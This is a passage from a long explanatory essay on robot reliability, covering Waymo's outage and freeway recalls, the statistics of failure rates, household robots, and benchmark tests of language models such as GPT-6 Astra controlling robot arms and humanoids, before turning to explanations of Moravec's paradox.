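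Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks also failed during the San Francisco power outage, which raises the question of what the cars would do if they could not reach anyone. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that cars would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and promised to revise its emergency procedures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

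Letting the cars decide more on their own shortens the queue for human help, but it removes a human check. The school bus case in Austin complicates the choice because the human check failed there.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how, in Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed off a lane. According to the recall notice, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

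The explanation about priorities is plausible. Braking hard or swerving at 65 mph is itself dangerous, so a program that compares risks may keep the car going. Such a program can be right nearly every time and still make the wrong choice when there are road workers in the lane ahead.

Problems continued after the June recall. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other cities. It then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes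 and one for places where people direct traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers writes that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals.

When a human driver misreads a road closure, the next driver may well notice the cones marking it. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so several of them could make the same mistake on the same day. But a correction can also reach the whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

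### The arithmetic of reliability

Unusual situations matter more in long tasks, because there are more chances for something to go wrong. If a robot does each of n steps correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step chore about 61 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the chore about 95 per cent of the time. To complete 99 out of 100 such chores, it needs about 99.98 per cent per step, or one mistake in 5,000 steps. By the same calculation, the 52 per cent average success rate in the Robot Olympics would correspond to 98.7 per cent per step if each task had 50 steps.

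This assumes that one mistake ruins the chore, but a robot that notices its mistakes can do much better. Suppose each step fails 1 per cent of the time, but the robot notices nine out of ten failures and tries again once. The failure rate per step drops to about 0.11 per cent, and the 50-step chore succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. In this example, noticing mistakes helps almost as much as making every step ten times more reliable. Trying again only helps when the mistake can be undone, as with a dropped sock but not a dropped glass.

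Proving that a robot is reliable also takes a lot of testing. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes 300 runs without failing, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 runs without a failure, or 250 hours of testing for a chore that lasts five minutes.

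The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even a driverless fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles to show that it was safer. Waymo passed that distance only in the second quarter of 2026.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble later use. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 attempts has a 74 per cent chance of not occurring in 300 runs, and the tests will never include a kind of drawer that the test kitchen lacks.

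### Preparing for rare situations

Engineers can make rare situations more common in the training data. They can search a fleet's recordings for school buses, or hire a bus and stage encounters on a closed track. If one recording in a million shows a situation and training uses that recording 1,000 times as often as the others, it makes up about a thousandth of what the network learns from. But if engineers have only 20 recordings to repeat, the network may memorize those 20 scenes instead of learning how to behave around buses in general.

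Simulators can provide more variety. Starting from a recorded encounter with a bus, engineers can change the light, move the bus, or have a child run out from behind it. They can also simulate collisions that would be too dangerous to stage. Driving suits simulation fairly well because the program mostly has to predict where things will move, and rarely how hard they will press on each other. But engineers have to think of a situation before they can simulate it. Waymo had considered a junction without working traffic lights, but was unprepared for thousands of them on one day.

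In a situation nobody anticipated, a driverless car can ask for help or stop, but only if its software detects that something is unusual. The car in Austin did detect this, but if the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the construction zones, nothing would have prompted them to ask for help. Stopping can also cause problems, as it did in San Francisco, and a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard.

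A taxi company can also keep its cars away from situations they handle badly, because it is free to turn down rides. In spring 2026 Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to a follow-up letter from NHTSA (2026).

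### Folding laundry reliably

Folding is the household task with the best reliability figures, though they depend heavily on what the robot has to fold. Rivière and Denain describe a test in which DYNA Robotics' DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, at roughly 60 per cent of human speed. Its success rate was 99.4 per cent, or about five failures. With so few failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent.

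DYNA's robots have also done paid work at a business called Monster Laundry, where they folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients. A quality check passed 99 per cent of the towels. Around 2,000 failed, but a badly folded towel is a minor problem because someone can fold it again.

These napkins and towels are nearly uniform. Physical Intelligence reports 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans, so the failure rate is five times as high. Jeans are common in a family's washing. If these rates hold and the failures are independent, a basket of 15 T-shirts and 5 pairs of jeans would be folded without a failure only about 11 per cent of the time. But on average only two of the 20 items would need refolding, which plenty of people would accept. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean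 with more than 90 per cent reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000.

A real laundry basket also contains rare cases, such as a fitted sheet, a jumper with one sleeve inside out, or a shirt with a pen in the pocket. Physical Intelligence's robot could fold shirts only if someone had already buttoned them. The company's π0.6 model did fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, so unfamiliar clothes are not a problem in themselves. A pen in a pocket is harder to test for, because researchers would have to think of putting it there.

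### Remote operators in buildings

Robots that work in buildings also depend on remote operators. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, said that many unusual cases needed a person to control the robot remotely. 1X's Neo, a humanoid priced at $20,000 or $500 a month, has watered plants in a demonstration that did not appear to be autonomous.

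This kind of help takes more work than Waymo's. Waymo's agent answers a question in a few seconds and the car goes on driving itself. A teleoperator has to move the robot's arms, and may need several minutes to free a trapped bin bag. If each robot needs a person for 10 per cent of its working time, one operator can look after at most ten robots. With ten, two or more would need help at the same moment about a quarter of the time, and at least one would have to wait.

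Remote help may still be the best way to deal with rare situations, since each time an operator steps in, the robot records a situation its policy couldn't handle. A fleet of working robots would therefore collect the examples that ordinary recordings lack. But customers would have to accept a stranger seeing into their bedrooms through the robot's cameras.

### How a home differs from a road

The experience with cars is only a partial guide to household robots, because the two jobs differ in ways that matter for rare situations.

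A driverless car that meets a situation it can't handle can usually slow down, pull over and wait. A household robot can also freeze, and at low speed this is often safe. But if it is holding a pan of hot oil or has left the tap running, freezing may be the wrong choice. Each chore needs its own safe way to stop partway through, such as setting down the pan or turning off the tap.

A driverless car has one main task, which is to get from one place to another without hitting anything. What Waymo's cars learn about cyclists on one trip is useful on the next. A household robot has to touch things all day, and each chore can fail in its own ways. Its engineers also can't rely on simulation as much, because the rare events in a kitchen often involve contact, such as a jar lid that sticks or a plate that is greasy on one side.

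Household robots have an advantage over driverless cars because their mistakes usually do less harm. A car that makes a mistake at 65 mph can kill several people, so Waymo needed extremely low failure rates before it could operate without a driver. Companies could start household robots on chores where a mistake, such as dropping a towel, does little harm. However, a robot heavy and strong enough to lift a full laundry basket could also hurt a child.

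Having many tasks causes the most difficulty in testing. Showing that a robot fails at one chore less than once in 1,000 attempts takes 3,000 runs without a failure. For 50 different chores, that comes to 150,000 runs, or 12,500 hours at five minutes each, and a major change to the robot's control policy could mean starting again. Waymo's 271 million miles all went toward essentially one task, driving.

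## Language models controlling robots

A company that wants a robot to do 50 chores can record examples of all 50, which is slow and expensive, or use a language model, which has already learned about nearly every chore from text and pictures. For years this knowledge helped robots plan but did little to help them control their movements. In September 2026, researchers found that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could choose a robot arm's movements well enough to finish simple tasks. They could now test directly how much knowledge of the physical world helps a model act in it.

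### Planning without moving

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, in which a language model did the planning and separate software did the moving. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge or going to the table. To choose the next one, SayCan multiplied two probabilities for each skill:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{useful next step}) \times P(\text{skill works from here})$$

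SayCan scored each skill by multiplying two numbers. A language model estimated how useful the skill would be as the next step, and a network trained on the robot's own experience estimated the chance that it would work. Suppose somebody has spilled a drink, and the language model gives 0.5 to picking up a sponge and 0.3 to going to the table. If there is no sponge within reach, the chance of success might be 0.1 for picking one up and 0.9 for driving to the table. The scores are then 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot drives to the table first. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a sensible sequence of skills for 84 per cent of requests and carried out 74 per cent of requests successfully.

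SayCan could only do what was on its list, because the language model could not move the arm. Williams (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that generating the movements turned out to be the bigger obstacle. Google then trained a language model further on robot recordings, which produced the vision-language-action models that now fold shirts and tidy bedrooms.

Language models also struggled to plan in a real building. In 2025 the company Andon Labs ran Butter-Bench, in which language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner and had to help deliver butter in an office. The robot had no hands, and ordinary software handled the driving. The best model still scored only 40 per cent, against 95 per cent for people. The models had most trouble with planning routes of several steps and with social cues.

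### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

Anthropic's safety researchers tried many ways of connecting a language model to a robot and found that the method of connection mattered about as much as the choice of model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests called Embody. In some tests, the model set the force of each motor. In others, it wrote a control program, trained a policy by reinforcement learning, or gave instructions to a policy that somebody else had trained.

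In one test, each model controlled a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After every movement, the model received new pictures and force readings from the gripper. The models often reached the right object, but the best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the task in only 5.5 per cent of its attempts, and several models never completed one.

Part of the problem was locating objects. The researchers added a cursor that the models could place on the camera image to get the name and distance of whatever was under it. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. Coloured depth maps, which contain much more information, made little difference. A compass reading was the most useful aid for a robot dog.

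Language models made some odd mistakes when controlling a physical robot dog. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table it was meant to reach and ran the robot at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin and classed it as out of the way, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. No model completed a full lap of the office corridors.

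### How a language model moves an arm

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. Within days, an OpenAI employee had used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that cost about $150. Astra was much better than earlier models at working in three dimensions, and it could specify where the gripper should go at each moment.

Robocurve, a start-up that builds tests for robots, connected Astra to a pair of real arms. According to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Machine Heart (机器之心), Astra receives the current position of the arms and pictures from a camera above the table and one on each wrist. It then outputs seven numbers for each arm, three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it should open. Conventional software moves the arms accordingly, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

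The conventional part is called inverse kinematics, which means calculating the joint angles that put the gripper in a given place. For a simple arm with two segments of length L that moves in a flat plane, the elbow has to bend away from straight by an angle θ, where

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d^2}{2L^2} - 1$$

and d is the distance from the shoulder to the target. With 30 cm segments, reaching a point 42 cm away takes a bend of about 90 degrees, and reaching 10 cm further takes about 60. The shoulder also has to turn by 15 degrees to keep the hand on the same line. "Ten centimetres further out" is easy to say, but the joint angles that achieve it aren't obvious, and real arms have six or seven joints.

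Language models do much worse when they have to supply these joint angles themselves. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large study led by the Chinese company SenseTime, found that on a set of simulated tasks Astra succeeded 16 per cent of the time when it gave gripper positions and 10 per cent when it gave joint angles. On BEHAVIOR, a test of long household activities, it succeeded 37 per cent of the time with gripper positions and 1 per cent with joint angles.

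A model can also write a short program instead of choosing each movement separately. The program might pick out the pixels that belong to a mug, convert them into points in space, calculate a grip and send the arm there. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared this approach with having Astra call one ready-made tool at a time. It reports that the code-writing version solved 96 tasks that the tool-calling version did not, while the reverse was true of 36. In just over half of the 96, the tool-calling version had reached its limit on model calls.

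### A block in a bowl and a piece in a puzzle

The most widely used test of these systems in autumn 2026 was RoboDojo, published in July by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026). It has 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Some require precision, such as inserting a key, and some require memory, such as watching another arm put objects in a basket and repeating the order. Others have many steps, vary the lighting and clutter, or use instructions that differ from the training examples. Another 18 tasks run on three kinds of real robot, which researchers can control over the internet so that every policy is tested with the same table and lighting.

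The team tested 30 robot policies. In September Astra briefly topped the ranking, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5, although nobody had designed it for the benchmark. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" yet but had "kind of shocked people".

In Robocurve's test on real robot arms, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 managed 8. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20 attempts. It usually found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the right place, but failed over the last few millimetres.

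A robot can miss the centre of a bowl by several centimetres and still drop a piece into it, but fitting the piece into a recess may require accuracy to within 1 mm. Suppose the piece comes down at a random point within 5 mm of the centre. The share of that circle within 1 mm of the centre is (1/5)², or 4 per cent, so a robot that gets three independent tries would succeed with the recess about 12 per cent of the time. It would succeed with the bowl every time, even if the model understood both tasks equally well.

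GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was much better. XDOF, a company that builds infrastructure for robots, tested it on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for two real robot arms, with 30 attempts at each task. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2 per cent, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before, and earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon, although the best one still fails more than half of its attempts.

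### Near-perfect scores, very slowly

The SenseTime-led team tested how well GPT-6 Astra could do under generous conditions. It let Astra study the recorded demonstrations that come with most robot benchmarks and write notes, example movements and small programs for each task, which Astra then had at the start of every test. The team did not change Astra's weights. It also ran a version of the tests that allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, which gave Astra time to notice mistakes and try again.

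Under these conditions Astra scored above 95 per cent on several simulated benchmarks, including a family of tests called LIBERO. This is much higher than the 5.5 per cent that Berman and colleagues reported on LIBERO tasks in July, though the task versions and the help available to the models differed. On RoboDojo, Astra succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts with the standard number of steps and 82 per cent with up to ten times as many.

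With the standard limit, a RoboDojo task involves 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With the longer limit, that rose to more than three and a half hours. It filled a pen holder in all five attempts, taking an average of over four hours. It never finished putting away a laptop and headphones, though it spent an average of almost 19 hours on the task. The simulator paused while the model computed, so the delay did not count against the score.

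The notes were less useful on tasks other than the ones they came from. Of RoboDojo's five groups of tasks, Astra did worst on the one with no demonstrations, where it had to rely on notes from the other four.

Some failures came from judging success by appearances. While hanging mugs on a stand, Astra saw a handle overlap a peg in the camera image and took the mug to be hanging. The peg didn't go through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In another task, Astra tipped over a cup, stood it up again and went on pouring, although the spilled liquid couldn't be recovered.

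### The same model on real robots

The team then connected Astra to eight kinds of real robot, with no demonstrations and usually a one-hour limit. A person wrote down information such as the joint limits and camera positions, and held an emergency stop.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up rigid objects and putting them down | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one industrial arm | 2 of 4 |
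| Finding things with an arm on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Putting a plug in a socket | 0 of 11 |

The score for rigid objects matches the simulated results and shows that the same general model can control very different machines. Inserting the plug is similar to placing the puzzle piece, but much harder. The gripper and plug hid the socket from the wrist camera, and some arms couldn't reach a position with a better view. A failed attempt often pushed the plug against the socket hard enough to trigger a safety stop, which ended the trial, whereas in a simulator Astra could have tried again.

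Astra sometimes found ways to work around a limited camera view. When it had to put a flower in a vase with one arm, the camera on that arm showed only the stem, and Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth of the vase, then put the flower in. People who teleoperate robots rarely do this because they can look at the vase themselves, so a policy trained on their recordings would have few examples to copy.

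Astra needed human help to grasp objects using hands with several fingers. It failed in all three attempts with programs it had written itself, and succeeded in all three attempts to grasp a toy with programs that a person had written. During repeated grasps, the finger joints stalled and heated up to 62 °C. Both attempts to collect flowers with another robot also ended because its torso overheated.

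The team also built a simulated flat in which the clock keeps running while the model computes. In one run, Astra was frying an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, and Astra didn't turn the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg set, by which time the egg was charred. In another run, it opened the fridge to put away the milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for almost eight minutes. Astra can answer that a fridge should be closed when asked, but it didn't apply this in the middle of a task. The team ran too few of these trials to give a failure rate.

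### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times in different scenes and kept only the notes and programs it had written. It then did the task in ten new scenes with other rooms, lighting and layouts. The table gives the ten tasks from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026):

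| Task | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows Black's mate in one |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum of the washing machine |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on the cart |
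| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5 per cent spilled |
| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20 per cent spilled |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model succeeded in every navigation attempt.

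The nine models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine. A young child can do both chores but would struggle with many of the sums.

The chess task is close to Moravec's own example, in which a grandmaster-level computer needed a person to type in the moves. A chess program can find a mate in one in almost no time, but here the model also had to recognise the pieces through the robot's camera, pick up the right one and put it on the right square. Piano, abacus, conveyor and navigation account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. The dishwasher can account for at most five more and the laundry for none, so the model must have succeeded in 16 to 21 of the 40 attempts at chess, shelving the box, pouring coffee and watering the plants.

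The split between thinking and handling doesn't fully explain the difference between tasks, since GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart every time, which requires precise handling. The part and the cart are rigid, so a program that works in practice runs has a good chance of working again in the test. Laundry changes shape whenever the robot touches it, and a dish has to go between the prongs of a rack. The abacus task combines an easy sum with small, predictable movements. The objects are simulated, so the scores could be quite different on a real humanoid.

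### Adding a trained policy

A language model can also supervise a policy trained on robot recordings. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements, and the language model accepts it, changes it or replaces it. The robotics company Galbot compared this with each part working alone in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026):

| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
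|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks (success rate) | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects (success rate) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with five-fingered hands (average score) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

On RoboDojo, π0.5 had been trained on the tasks and supplied 86 per cent of the movements in the combined system. Astra mostly stepped in when the policy missed an object or reached for the wrong one. The combination did best on tasks with hard movements, such as folding clothes. On RoboLab, the policy had no training on the tasks, and Astra did slightly better without its suggestions. Astra's 98 per cent there also depends on the choice of tasks. The SenseTime-led team ran it on the full RoboLab set and got 57 per cent with the standard number of steps.

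In Anthropic's July tests, every language model that supervised a trained policy made it worse at tasks it already knew. Mythos Preview overruled the policy too often and did worse than two older Claude models. The strongest models succeeded a few times on three new tasks that the policy always failed. A supervisor therefore has to recognise when the policy is about to fail, which is a different skill from doing the task.

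Having a strong model choose from a list of ready-made movements, as in the original SayCan, may now limit what it can do. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes tests by the data company Toloka with a real two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the arms itself, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time in a test of choosing the right object, against 30 per cent for conventional software. In an easier test, where it had to choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded only 25 per cent of the time.

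### Delay and cost

A walking robot, unlike one standing still, can't wait for its next instruction. Galbot had Astra produce the movements for 30 seconds of simulated walking over an obstacle course. This took 250 calls to the model at an average of 40 seconds each, or two hours and 46 minutes of computing, and the robot didn't reach the goal in any of five attempts. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot directly would take about 83 decisions a second, while language models that answered without extra reasoning made 0.2 to 0.4 a second.

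Real humanoids avoid this problem by leaving balance to a separate controller. In the SenseTime-led study, Astra sent a real G1 commands to turn, walk and stop, and the manufacturer's software moved the legs. All three attempts succeeded. But when Astra controlled the arms, the robot stood idle for about 90 per cent of the time while the model computed, and one attempt to pick up a toy and drop it took over an hour.

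Each decision also costs money, because companies charge for language models by the token. In September 2026, Astra cost $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 per million for input it had already processed, and $50 per million for output. Most of the input in a robot task has been processed before, because the model receives the whole history again at every step. The SenseTime-led team found that about 98 per cent of its tokens were in this $1 category, and used $1 per million as a rule of thumb.

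| Task | Approximate cost in tokens |
|---|---|
| Simple task with real arms (Robocurve) | $0.94 per attempt |
| One kitchen step in simulation (*Fewer Tokens, Better Action*) | $0.95 per attempt |
| Choosing the right object with real arms (Toropov) | $5 per attempt |
| RoboDojo in simulation with up to ten times the steps | $39 per attempt |
| The hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots (Playground) | $115 per completed task |

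The Robocurve figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026), which gives $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1. These prices are high for such simple work. Workers at the Amazon warehouse where Vulcan was tested stowed 243 items an hour. If a worker costs $25 an hour, that is about 10 cents an item, roughly a ninth of what Astra costs to put one block in a bowl.

### How fast the models are improving

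Playground, which ranks robot policies, measures progress with a rating like the one for chess players. A policy's odds of scoring higher than a rival on the same benchmark are

$$\text{odds} = 10^{\,\Delta/400}$$

where Δ is the difference between their ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points ahead of π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, so its odds against π0 are about 100 to 1. For two years the leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months, and since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August, and then the leader's odds on them rose 21-fold in three months.

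On RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model is far ahead of π0 but completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes around 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground calculates that if progress continues for another year at its pace since September, the leading system will complete nine in ten of these tasks, taking about three minutes and $12 for each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter.

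The predicted savings come entirely from fewer failures. When one attempt in ten succeeds, $115 per completed task works out to about $11.50 per attempt. If nine in ten succeeded at that price, each success would cost about $13. The calculation therefore assumes that a successful attempt takes no longer than a failed one does today. The SenseTime-led results give some reason to doubt this, because Astra's success rate on RoboDojo tripled only when its computing time roughly quadrupled. Faster or cheaper models, however, would lower the cost of each attempt.

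The new trend also covers only three months. Two releases in eight days, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, added 281 points, which multiplies the odds by five. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the subject. But XDOF's results, from a separate test with real arms, also show rapid improvement.

### Will general models replace specialised ones?

OpenAI closed the robotics team behind the Rubik's Cube hand partly because robot data was scarce. Its language model now beats many policies trained on that kind of data. Zeeshan Zia, a principal scientist at Amazon, concluded that the "OpenAI of robotics" might be OpenAI itself rather than Physical Intelligence or Skild AI. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be good at both reasoning and movement.

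Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything. It is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on a robot, so a robot would need its own smaller model in case the internet connection fails, especially if it handles something dangerous such as hot oil.

Specialised training also still helps with tasks that require precise contact. Physical Intelligence found that a general robot policy could easily pick up a screwdriver but needed further reinforcement learning to line it up quickly and accurately with a small screw. Astra has the same weakness with the plug and the puzzle piece. A language model could in principle set up and run that training, but when Berman and colleagues tried this on simple control problems, most models did better by writing a control program directly.

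For now, the cheapest approach that works is to call the large model rarely. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for tasks that need memory, such as finding an object after something has covered it. Astra chooses the next step, π0.5 carries it out, and a small model checks whether the step is finished. The system succeeded in 79 per cent of simulated attempts, almost 35 percentage points more than the best earlier method that had no privileged information. It called Astra fewer than four times per attempt and took 81 seconds on average.

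The distinction between general and specialised models may be fading. Playground found that language models that code well usually control robots well, but GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground thinks their developers have started training them specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm it. If so, the recent gains are weaker evidence that general knowledge turns into physical skill by itself, and stronger evidence that a model with a lot of general knowledge can learn physical skills quickly.

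## Does the paradox predict what machines will find hard?

In September 2026 a general language model could put a block in a bowl but could rarely fit a puzzle piece into its recess. By November its successor could tie a knot in a rope. Someone forecasting from Moravec's paradox would probably have expected slower progress. But the paradox is only an observation, and to forecast from it, one needs to know why seeing and moving are hard for machines. Researchers have offered four explanations: evolution, computation, awareness and data.

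The seven cases help to choose between the explanations, because a good one should also account for the order in which robots became able to do the tasks. People find nearly all of the tasks easy, so ease for people can't explain why robots walked years before they could fold a stranger's shirt, or why driverless taxis arrived before robots that tidy bedrooms.

### Old skills and new ones

In *Mind Children*, Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. He thought the parts of the brain that see and move hold a billion years of experience of the world, and he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this account, an engineer who builds a walking machine is trying to match abilities that evolution has refined for far longer than the reasoning people use to play chess. People don't notice how difficult seeing and moving are because they do both so well.

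Erdil thinks a skill's evolutionary age helps predict how hard it will be for machines, but that age alone isn't enough. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. So he adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication doesn't meet the second, because an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species does it badly.

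As a rough forecasting rule, Erdil also expects AI to take over a task earlier if people with the same amount of practice differ greatly at it. When natural selection has strongly optimized a skill, nearly everyone is close to the best available design, so people differ little in it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge difficulty by the gap between an ordinary person and the best, so they mistake skills with little variation for easy ones.

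In December 2024 he expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science to be automated early, along with software engineering, novel writing, music and parts of senior management. He thought the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer to automate. Two years later that order looks right for mathematics and programming, and no robot is close to doing a plumber's job.

The method is less useful for comparing physical tasks with each other. People differ little in walking or in picking up a cup, yet robots learned to walk much sooner than they learned to handle cups. Few people can do a backflip, but that gives the method little support, because Erdil's comparison assumes equal practice and most people have never tried to learn one.

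The age of a skill is an even worse guide. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years and have walked on land for more than 350 million. Primates have had grasping hands for perhaps 60 million years, and human ancestors started making stone tools about 3 million years ago. If older skills were harder to build, robots should have mastered using their hands before walking and sight. But software became good at recognising objects around 2012, four-legged robots were learning to walk in minutes of simulated training by 2021, and hands are still the weak point. Human hands do depend on much older machinery for reaching and touching, but if that counts towards a skill's age, it is hard to say how old any skill is or to rank skills by age.

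Moravec also thought that reasoning works only because older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Language models now reason well without having moved a body, but they learned from text written by people who had bodies, so their success doesn't clearly refute his claim.

### What the genome can carry

Genes have to carry whatever evolution passes on, and they have little room. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how little. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Specifying which neuron one connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would take

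$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is some 600,000 times what the genome holds.

Erdil and Zador draw nearly opposite conclusions from this. Erdil concludes that evolution produced the brain's architecture and its way of learning, while each person's experience sets the strengths of the connections. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that most animal behaviour is innate, because genes can hold compact rules for making the connections even though they can't list them. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

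*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes a version of this idea for artificial networks. The researchers compress a network's connections into a much smaller "genome", then use it to set the starting weights of a network, which can perform well before any further training. So a small genome doesn't rule out inherited skill. Zador also calls humans an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, so his argument is stronger for spiders than for people picking up cups.

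His view suggests a fairer way to compare robots with children. He thinks training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. A network with no robot pretraining got only 9 per cent of the way through the Robot Olympics chores. On this view, it had some practice but had inherited almost nothing about moving an arm.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, pointed out that each animal has to learn for itself, while a company can copy what one machine has learned into all the others. So even if evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce a skill, engineers only have to match it once.

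### Counting computations

Moravec's other explanation was computation. The 1998 version of his estimate from the retina starts with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Each reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second}$$

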